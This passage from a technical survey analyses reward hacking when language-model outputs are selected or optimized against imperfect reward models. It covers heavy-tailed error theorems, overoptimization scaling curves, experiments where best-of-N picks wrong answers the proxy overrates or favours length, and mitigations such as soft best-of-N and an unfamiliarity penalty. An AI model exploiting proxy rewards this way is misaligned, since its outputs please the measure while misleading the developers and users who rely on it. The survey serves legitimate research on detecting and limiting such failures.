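Smoothing can still help by limiting drift. In the three-response example with calibrated scores, $b=11$ and unlimited samples, soft best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of 9.7, while the coefficient for best-of-N approaches 100. Soft best-of-N has an average true reward of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for best-of-N at its best $N$.

### What a small KL divergence permits

In an earlier example, a policy with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 made a rare response 10,000 times as common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved an extreme version of this for heavy-tailed rewards, where very high values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Formally, $R$ is heavy-tailed if $e^{st}\Pr(R>t)$ goes to infinity with $t$ for every $s>0$.

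Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. Then for any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy meets the target within the limit. To construct one, take the responses that score above $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. They add at least about $c$ to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

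$$\frac ct\,\log\frac1{\Pr(R>t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, let $\Pr(R>t)=t^{-3}$. About one response in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. Raising the probability of such responses to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $\Pr(R>t)=e^{-t}$, raising the probability of scores above $t$ to $10/t$ also adds about 10 to the average, but the KL divergence is about 10 for large $t$.

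If true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average true reward, even when its proxy reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimization fails to improve quality, not that it does harm. But by the same construction, if the severity of harm is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from it can have arbitrarily large expected harm.

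This theorem needs no assumption about how errors relate to quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence without limit, so true reward could still rise. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Rewards over a finite set of responses cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, so in practice the result applies to scores that look heavy-tailed over the relevant range.

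A chi-squared penalty does not have this gap if the error has finite variance, because the average error then grows no faster than the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.0003, the coverage coefficient is about 100 million.

### Heavy-tailed error under best-of-N

Best-of-N cannot pick out the policy in that construction, because its distribution depends only on $N$ and the ranking. Kwa and colleagues have another theorem that is closer to it, about keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$. Write the proxy as true reward plus an error. The theorem has three conditions:

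- The error is independent of true reward.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent errors is very large, this is then usually because just one of them is.
- True reward has a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $t$.

The average true reward of the responses above the threshold then returns to that of the reference policy as $t$ rises, because almost all extreme scores come from extreme errors.

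The theorem applies directly to Sriraman and Block's top-fraction rule because that rule selects responses above a threshold. It also applies to best-of-N, which is equivalent to choosing a threshold at random and then drawing a response above it. On average, the threshold keeps the top $2/(N+1)$ of responses, so it becomes extreme as $N$ grows.

An example shows how much the tail of the error distribution matters. Suppose half of all responses are good, with true reward 1, and the rest have true reward 0. The error is independent of quality. The table gives the share of the highest-scoring responses that are good under three error distributions: a power law with $\Pr(X>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a standard normal distribution.

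| Responses kept | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top tenth | 78% | 73% | 87% |
| Top thousandth | 57% | 73% | 97% |
| Top millionth | 51% | 73% | Over 99% |

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure in KL-regularized training. In best-of-N, however, compressing the scores into a bounded range or calibrating them doesn't change which sample is selected, because the scores stay in the same order.

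### Light-tailed and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues also proved that threshold selection can raise the average true reward of the selected responses without limit. This holds if the error is independent of true reward and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and if true reward has a finite mean but no upper limit. They state a similar theorem for KL-regularized optimization with light tails, but it also requires tails thinner than exponential. For example, if true reward is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the tilted policy exists only for temperatures above 1, and its average true reward stays below 1.

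Whether the error is independent of true reward matters at least as much as how heavy its tail is. Suppose true reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact, except for responses with true reward between −1 and 1, where the error is light-tailed (normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2). Nearly all the highest scores then go to these middling responses, so extreme selection yields an average true reward of about 1, although much better responses exist. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the middling responses.) If the same error instead affects only responses with true reward between −2 and −1, extreme selection yields about −1, which is worse than a random draw.

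Kwa and colleagues looked at the tails of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The highest-scoring text they could find by searching was only 1.9 points above the average, and Llama would almost never write it. Using that text for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is good evidence against heavy tails in that model, although 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about rarer responses, and light-tailed scores do not strictly imply light-tailed errors.

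Earlier experiments had found that quality falls, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors depend on quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. It finds the strong form when the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. It also describes a benign case, in which the correlation between goal and measure falls to zero under selection while the average value of the goal keeps rising. A low correlation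 among the top-scoring responses therefore doesn't by itself show reward hacking.

### Choosing a measure for an application

| Measure | Can a developer estimate it? | What it can miss | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise error | Yes, from preferences between random pairs | Errors among the highest scores, and the size of any harm | Chat preferences |
| Mean squared error | Only where true reward is a number | Rare large errors, and the order of similar responses | Binary verification |
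| Largest error, or tilted error with large $b$ | Rarely, since the worst response may never appear in a sample | How common the error is | Rare severe harms, if a limit can be proved |
| KL divergence | Yes, from log-probabilities, or from $N$ for best-of-N | Rare responses that become far more common | Checking that a trained model has changed little |
| Coverage coefficient or $\mathcal E_M$ of a comparator | Yes, if a checker recognises good responses | All errors of the reward model | Choosing $N$ for binary verification |
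| Largest probability ratio of the selection rule | Yes, it is at most $N$ for best-of-N and $M$ for the top-fraction rule | How common harm was at the start | Rare severe harms |

For binary verification, the checker's false positive rate matters most, relative to the model's success rate. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and its checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. The checker's mean squared error is only 0.0099, but about half of the accepted solutions are wrong, and drawing more samples does not change that fraction. A developer can measure both rates by checking a sample of accepted solutions more thoroughly.

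For chat, pairwise error fits the available data best. Sriraman and Block show why squared error can mislead here. In their construction, a few responses are excellent, the rest differ only slightly from one another in quality, and the proxy's error is just large enough to scramble the order of the rest. If 10% are excellent, the pairwise error is at least 20%, however small the squared error gets. Each of these mistakes counts fully toward win rate but hardly changes average reward.

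Pairwise error is hard to measure at the level the theory requires, though. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labelled pairs with no mistakes, and people disagree with each other far too often to make that possible.

For rare severe harms, the most useful measures are the base rate of harm and the largest probability ratio, because their product is an upper bound on how often harm can occur, regardless of the reward model's errors. No measure of average error or KL divergence gives a comparable guarantee.

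### Observations that would decide between the measures

The most informative observation for best-of-N is how true reward changes with proxy rank. Let $q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at rank $u$, where $u=0.99$ means that a response outscores 99% of the others. If ties are negligible, the average true reward of best-of-N is exactly

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,q(u)\,du.$$

This curve predicts the result for every $N$, while each error measure summarises only part of it. A developer can estimate the curve by scoring 10,000 responses to a prompt and labelling a few dozen from each of several score bands, such as the bottom 90%, the next 9% and the top 1%. In the three-response example, labels from the top 1% would be enough to reveal the flawed response.

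If $q$ keeps rising up to the highest ranks on most prompts, the worst-case results of Huang and colleagues matter little at practical values of $N$. If $q$ falls below the reference policy's average at the highest ranks, the error must depend on quality, because with an independent error a better response would always be at least as likely to pass any threshold. Dependent errors do occur in practice, since Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall below that of a single sample when they used their smallest reward model on school mathematics.

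To choose between average reward and win rate, evaluators could rate each response on its own and also pick which of two responses they prefer. If the average rating falls while the win rate still rises as $N$ grows, the size of the losses matters, and win rate is the wrong objective for that application.

Researchers could test whether KL divergence predicts reward hacking by comparing policies with the same KL divergence but different coverage coefficients, such as a best-of-N policy and a model trained by reinforcement learning. If the gap between proxy and true reward is about the same for both, KL divergence is a good enough warning sign. If the gap is much larger for the policy with the larger coverage coefficient, developers should limit that coefficient instead.

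## Whether drawing more samples lowers quality in practice

To measure how true reward changes with $N$, researchers need quality labels for thousands of responses to every prompt, far more than they can practically collect from people. They instead use a large reward model in place of human judges, or choose tasks whose answers a program can check. Both kinds of experiment have produced curves in which true reward falls as $N$ grows, but the size of the fall and the $N$ at which it begins depend heavily on the reward model used to select responses.

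### The 2022 scaling curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took the first approach. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they generated responses with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, used each proxy to select the best of N, and recorded the gold scores of the selected responses.

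Gold reward rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, computed as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, the gain over a single sample followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ determines how fast the gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to $N=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores.

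The curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gold reward falls slowly as $N$ increases past the peak, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$. If gold reward peaks at $N=100$, best-of-1000 keeps about 92% of the maximum gain, and it takes about 5 million samples to lose all of it. If the proxy is bad enough that gold reward peaks at $N=10$, the gain is gone by about $N=740$.

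They also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Because they tested only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that a stronger base model doesn't make the decline start earlier.

Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which needed far more KL divergence both to improve gold reward and to start damaging it through reward hacking. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues did not measure the coverage coefficient, so their experiment does not show whether it would be better.

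Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline occurs mainly because selection finds responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. They caution that the gold model and the proxies may be too similar, since all are GPT-3 models. If the proxies share some of the gold model's mistakes, they look more accurate than they would if compared with human judgment.

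### How much the training data matters

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of preference dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale to look for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

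For each proxy they took the highest gold reward at any $N$. This peak closely followed $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 80.3% for one in $\sqrt M$, so the data hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. Returns diminish quickly under both. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

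The square root comes from an idealised model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has KL divergence at most $K$ and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, its gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Beyond some $K$, only more comparisons can raise this limit. For best-of-N, where $K$ is roughly $\log N$, Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds together imply that the largest useful $N$ grows at a rate between $\sqrt M$ and $M$. With the ideal proxy used in their proof, gold reward levels off and never falls. Scarce data can therefore explain a plateau, but a decline also requires a proxy that is overconfident about responses on which it has little data.

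The experiment provides weaker evidence about very large $N$. Each prompt has 8,192 stored responses, so at $N=8{,}192$ only one response per prompt can win, and the estimate rests on 128 responses. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best $N$ on the same prompts they used to report the peak.

### Mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Huang and colleagues used the second approach, with a binary reward for the final answer. They tested on about 1,000 school problems from GSM8K, 512 competition problems from MATH, and roughly 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, generated about 20,000 responses to each question. Huang and colleagues drew random batches of up to 8,192 of these responses and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

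They scored the responses with four public reward models and compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, which limits drift through its own parameter $\beta$. The table gives results for Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy from a single sample, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. Best-of-N used $N=8{,}192$ samples, and InferenceTimePessimism could use up to as many.

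| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1% | +0.9 ± 0.9% | +3.3 ± 4.0% | +3.4 ± 3.8% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 ± 1.1% | +5.6 ± 0.9% | +15.4 ± 4.3% | +18.4 ± 4.0% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 ± 1.0% | +12.0 ± 0.9% | +41.7 ± 4.4% | +41.5 ± 4.3% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 ± 1.0% | +12.4 ± 0.9% | +21.7 ± 4.2% | +26.7 ± 4.0% |

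The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N made Phi-3-Mini worse than a single sample, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N was slightly ahead, but by less than the margin of error. Most of the other differences are also within the margin of error, especially on MMLU, where the standard errors are around five or six points.

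The same pattern holds for the other base models. Huang and colleagues report results for 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model. Best-of-8192 did worse than a single sample in nine of them, all with the OASST reward model, and five of those nine losses exceed two standard errors. The largest was a 20% drop for Mistral 7B on MATH. With the other three reward models, best-of-8192 always beat a single sample. A smaller $N$ may have done better still, but in some cases accuracy kept rising as $N$ grew.

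Pessimism can also yield a smaller improvement than best-of-N. On GSM8K with ARMO-RM, best-of-N improved Mistral 7B by 63.7% and the pessimistic method improved it by only 53.2%, a difference well outside the error. In principle a smaller $\beta$ should close most of that gap, so the gap may be due to the values of $\beta$ that Huang and colleagues tried.

The comparison favours the pessimistic method in one respect, because it uses the best $\beta$ found afterwards while best-of-N is fixed at $N=8{,}192$. When Huang and colleagues tuned $N$ as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the binary reward, which is the favourable case for best-of-N in their theory. The experiments do support the claim that, at a fixed $\beta$, extra samples almost never hurt the pessimistic method. This gives some protection to a developer who has a poor reward model and doesn't know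 when to stop sampling.

The four reward models in the table differ in training data and design as well as size, and on MATH the 3-billion-parameter model beat the largest by a wide margin. The table therefore doesn't establish a general rule about reward model size.

### Newer reward models and 10,000 responses per problem

In October 2026, Yano and colleagues published measurements with stronger reward models. They used an existing collection of 10,000 responses per problem, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The table shows accuracy with two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Allen Institute for AI's RB2. The "hacking" columns cover only the problems where reward hacking occurred.

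| $N$ | Skywork, all | Skywork, hacking | RB2, all | RB2, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% | 31.5% | 19.0% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 16.2% | 33.0% | 18.0% |
| 1,024 | 37.9% | 15.3% | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| 4,096 | 39.0% | 10.7% | 34.1% | 11.4% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 34.3% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy kept rising up to $N=8{,}192$, as it did with two smaller Skywork models, but 256 times as many samples added only six percentage points with Skywork and three with RB2. Accuracy also collapsed on some problems even as the average rose. Problems were put in the hacking group because their accuracy declined, so only the timing of that decline is informative. Little of it happened before $N=256$, and most came after $N=1{,}000$.

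The experiment's design may explain part of the steep drop at the end. A batch of 8,192 uses most of the 10,000 stored responses, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether a single top-scoring response is correct.

Yano and colleagues also measured the score distributions that their theory of competing tails depends on. In about 71% of cases, correct responses had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong responses varied more. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually fall in all of these cases. Overall accuracy still rose, which suggests that the turning point is often beyond the number of samples drawn. For responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored by the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the formula for the turning point, $N^\star$, gives about 125 on GSM8K and about 25,000 on MATH when applied to the reported averages. These estimates are crude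 because they pool many problems and the real scores are skewed, but they show that the turning point can differ greatly between two mathematics tasks with the same reward model.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A pass-or-fail check behaves differently from a graded score. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether those programs were correct.

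Weaker models more often passed the original tests with wrong programs. When a checker accepts some wrong answers, more attempts cannot fix this, so the accuracy a weak model can reach is limited. If 80% of its accepted programs are correct, it cannot match a stronger model that succeeds 85% of the time on its first try, however many attempts it makes.

In this setting, accuracy levels off as more samples are drawn, but usefulness can fall if a wrong program is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a negative value. When that negative value was −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even when they ignored the computation used.

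This happens because later attempts go mostly to hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, and each attempt at one yields a correct program 90% of the time and never a wrong program that passes. On the other half, each attempt yields a correct program 1% of the time and a wrong one that passes 2% of the time. About 2% of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt per problem, and about 32% are wrong with up to 100. If one wrong accepted program cancels out four correct ones, the best limit is two attempts, because by then nearly all the easy problems are solved, and two out of three programs accepted on the hard ones are wrong.

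Mistakes accumulated much more gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would help more than a different stopping rule. Their study used tests written by people, but developers will often have to rely on tests written by a model, and these tests can also reject correct programs.

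### Telling the causes apart

When best-of-N stalls or declines as $N$ grows, the most useful way to find the cause is to compare it with an oracle that always picks the truly best response in the batch. If the oracle keeps improving, the proxy is the problem. This was common in Yano and colleagues' data, where the gap between the oracle and best-of-N often widened with $N$.

If the oracle's curve is flat too, the base model does not produce better responses within that number of draws. A better reward model would not help, and more samples do no harm as long as the selection rule can recognise the good responses already in the batch. Training can make the model reach this limit with fewer samples. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a case in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered the quality of best-of-N at large $N$. A likely reason is that such training concentrates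 probability on fewer kinds of solution, so additional samples mostly repeat earlier ones.

Selection for superficial traits is a form of proxy error, but it is worth checking separately because it shifts the selected responses in the same direction across many prompts. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A developer can check for this by plotting the average length of the selected responses against $N$, and by testing whether the proxy still picks the better of two responses of similar length.

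Correcting for length may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related training methods and found a similar rise and fall in quality. A length correction did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length. The finding concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about best-of-N, but it suggests that correcting one flaw in a proxy can lead to outputs that exploit another.

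### The decline at the N people use

Most uses of best-of-N draw far fewer samples than these experiments did. *WebGPT* used at most 64 samples, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used best-of-8 to test its method for judging responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls beyond about 64 to 256 samples.

The measurements do not support a single $N$ above which quality falls. With the Skywork and RB2 reward models, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples. Even on the problems where hacking eventually occurred, accuracy changed by only about a percentage point between 32 and 256 samples. Gao and colleagues' curve likewise implies that moderately overshooting the best $N$ lowers quality only slightly. With a reasonably good reward model and $N$ up to 64, average quality therefore seems unlikely to drop noticeably. A drop is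 a real danger with a weak reward model, and even five attempts can be too many when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than returning none.

This conclusion rests mostly on experiments with models that are small or date from 2024 or earlier. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a reward model to detect, and none of these experiments tests that with a current frontier model. They also don't show how well a developer would do when choosing $N$ or $\beta$ in advance for a new task, without the labels that the researchers used to find the best setting.

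The evidence is most limited for tasks with graded quality, where the theory predicts the most harm from drawing more samples. Huang and colleagues' main experiments check only final answers, and the two studies that grade quality use another reward model as the judge. Human ratings of the same responses at large $N$ would show whether the decline on open-ended tasks is worse than these curves indicate.

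## Other selection rules meant to prevent reward hacking

The chi-squared and top-fraction rules, like best-of-N, use only the scores. A selection rule can also use labels of true quality, signs that a response is unfamiliar to the reward model, the shape of the score distribution, or agreement among the samples. Soft best-of-N uses none of this extra information and only loosens best-of-N's rule of always picking the highest-scoring response.

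### Soft best-of-N with strong and weak reward models

Aminian and colleagues tested whether soft best-of-N, which favours high-scoring responses more strongly as its inverse temperature $b$ increases, helps when the reward model is poor. Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, generated up to 256 responses to each prompt in Attaq, a set of questions meant to expose unsafe behaviour. GPT-4o rated the selected responses for harmlessness, and these ratings served as the true reward.

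With a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, ArmoRM, the normalised ratings ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85. With the weaker Beaver 7B, best-of-N declined at large $N$, and soft best-of-N with a suitable $b$ reduced the decline. But all the ratings in that test lay between about 0.48 and 0.52, so soft best-of-N improved them by a few hundredths at most. The judge's instructions may have added noise of that size, because they define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then ask for an answer of 1, 2 or 3.

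Aminian and colleagues chose $b$ by trying a range of values and comparing the judge's ratings. They tried values from 8 to 256 for ArmoRM, but only 0.1 to 1 for a third reward model with 13 billion parameters. They used calibrated scores, for which $b=1$ is a very mild preference. With unlimited samples, the selected response wins 58% of comparisons by the proxy's own ranking at $b=1$ and 87.5% at $b=8$.

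Smoothing takes almost no computation, but calibrating the scores took 256 responses per prompt, which may be more than a developer planned to draw. Smoothing also gains less from a good reward model. If the ranking is perfect, best-of-256 wins 99.6% of comparisons, compared with 87.5% for $b=8$.

Aminian and colleagues also ran InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared algorithm, in the same setting and found that it performed comparably to soft best-of-N. They prefer soft best-of-N because it is easier to implement and tune.

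### Tuning with labelled true rewards

If choosing $b$ requires labels anyway, a developer can use them to look directly for the peak in average true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) do this with HedgeTune in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. HedgeTune expresses the derivative of average true reward as an expectation, estimates that expectation from labelled responses, and uses a root-finding method such as bisection to find where it is zero.

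For best-of-N with negligible ties, average true reward is the integral of $Nu^{N-1}q(u)$, where $q(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$. Treating $N$ as continuous and differentiating gives the condition

$$\mathbb E_{u\sim\pi_N}\Big[q(u)\Big(\frac1N+\log u\Big)\Big]=0.$$

Under best-of-N, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the bracketed term averages zero. The condition therefore means that true reward and log-rank are uncorrelated among the selected responses. Increasing $N$ raises the expected true reward while this correlation is positive and lowers it once the correlation is negative. In the three-response example, the condition holds at $N\approx17.4$.

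The same approach can set $b$ in soft best-of-N or the parameter $\mu$ in Best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean $\mu$ and returns the highest-scoring one. All the draws have rank below $u$ with probability $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, so the selected rank has density $(\mu u+1)e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. Unlike $N$, $\mu$ need not be a whole number, but Best-of-Poisson still does slightly worse in the example. Its best $\mu$, about 16.8, gives a true reward of 0.753, compared with 0.760 for best-of-17.

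HedgeTune adds no computation at inference time, but it needs labels, which usually come from other prompts. Suppose half of all prompts look like the three-response example, and on the other half the reward model correctly scores the flawed response lowest. The best single $N$ for all prompts is then about 26, with an average true reward of 0.85. Tuning $N$ separately for each kind of prompt would give 0.88, because more samples always help on the second kind. If true reward falls and then recovers as $N$ grows, a root can also be a low point instead of a peak, so checking the curve on both sides of the root is worthwhile.

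### Penalising what the reward model does not know

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for a warning sign that needs no labels. Their premise is that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about responses unlike those it has learned from. They adapt an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that a trained predictor gets wrong. Their method, caution, lowers a response's score for the same reason:

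1. Take the hidden state, a list of internal numbers, that the first 10 layers of the reward model compute for a prompt and response.
2. Train a second network to reproduce that hidden state, using the base model's own responses to up to 5,000 training prompts.
3. For each new candidate, compute the squared difference $d(x,y)$ between the predicted and actual hidden states.
4. Return the candidate with the highest $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,d(x,y)$.

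The penalty is small for responses like those in the training set and larger for unusual ones. Computing it takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 responses per question. They used an OASST reward model from the same family as the weakest reward model in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, test whether the penalty works on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best $N$ and at $N=512$.

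| Task | $N$ | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Best | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Best | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The GSM8K result is impressive because caution at $N=512$ is more accurate than best-of-N at its best $N$. A developer could therefore have drawn all 512 responses without knowing which $N$ was best for best-of-N. On the other two tasks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's score. Selecting by the penalty alone amounts to choosing the response most typical of the base model, which is closer to sharpening than to ordinary best-of-N.

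Some of the improvement seems to come from formatting. In one example, a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry had the highest reward of 1,000 responses, and caution moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was large because the answer ignored the required format. The reward model's score of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a format problem, since many of those questions have only a few possible answers and guessing would score much higher. A simple check for badly formatted answers might have achieved part of the gain.

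The user must choose $\lambda$, which in the tests sets the mix of reward and penalty, from 0 for reward only to 1 for penalty only. At $N=512$ on GSM8K, accuracy was 72.5% at $\lambda=0.2$, 76.0% at 0.4, and about 80% or 81% from 0.6 upwards. When the predictor's target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own layers, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. More powerful predictors that copied the reward model's architecture reproduced the hidden states better but selected worse responses, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well.

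### What the linear-Gaussian analysis proves

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model where each response is a normally distributed vector. The true reward is linear in a few relevant directions of that vector, and the proxy is the true reward plus an error that is linear in the remaining directions.

Let true reward have standard deviation $s$ and the error have standard deviation $e$, and suppose that they are independent. Let $M_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables, which is close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for large $N$. A perfect reward model would achieve $sM_N$ on average. Best-of-N selects a response whose proxy reward averages $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\,M_N$, and a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that is true reward. It therefore achieves

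$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+e^2/s^2}}\,M_N.$$

If the error varies as much as true reward, this is 71% of what a perfect reward model would achieve, at every $N$.

For caution, suppose that the penalty accurately measures how far a response extends in the irrelevant directions, and that $\lambda$ is large enough that the penalised score never exceeds true reward. The selected response's true reward is then at least its penalised score, which is at least the penalised score of the response with the highest true reward in the batch. That response's penalised score falls below its true reward by, on average, $\lambda$ times the typical length in the irrelevant directions. This average does not depend on $N$, because selecting by true reward does not change the distribution of that length. The loss of best-of-N grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$, so caution has the smaller loss once $N$ is large enough.

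This is a fairly weak argument for using caution against reward hacking. In the model, best-of-N never gets worse as $N$ grows, because the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The guarantee can also take an extremely large $N$ to overtake best-of-N. With 100 irrelevant directions of equal variance, an error that depends on one of them, and $e=s$, it does so only beyond $N=10^{250}$. At ordinary values of $N$, caution with the smallest permitted $\lambda$ does worse than best-of-N, achieving about 63% of the perfect result, because random variation in the penalty adds noise to the ranking.

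The proof also assumes that the predictor's training data lie entirely in the relevant directions, while the candidates vary in all directions. In the experiments, the training data and the candidates come from the same base model, so the GSM8K result is better evidence for caution than the theorem. Caution can still fail when a correct solution is unusual, or when the reward model scores a familiar kind of mistake too highly.

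### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, which sets the degree of pessimism separately for each prompt. It normalises the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and bases the degree of pessimism on how the highest ones are distributed. It needs neither labels nor a second network.

Let $r_{(1)}\ge r_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the sorted scores and $K$ about $\sqrt N$. The method computes

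$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

and then picks a response with probability proportional to

$$\Big(1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\Big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights approach the exponential weights of soft best-of-N. At $\alpha=2$ they are linear in the score. Suppose $N=100$, $\kappa_0=0.1$ and the eleventh-highest score is 0.80. If the ten scores above it are all about 0.90, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.69 and $\alpha$ is 1.87, so the weights are close to linear. If they are all about 0.81, $\alpha$ is only 1.34.

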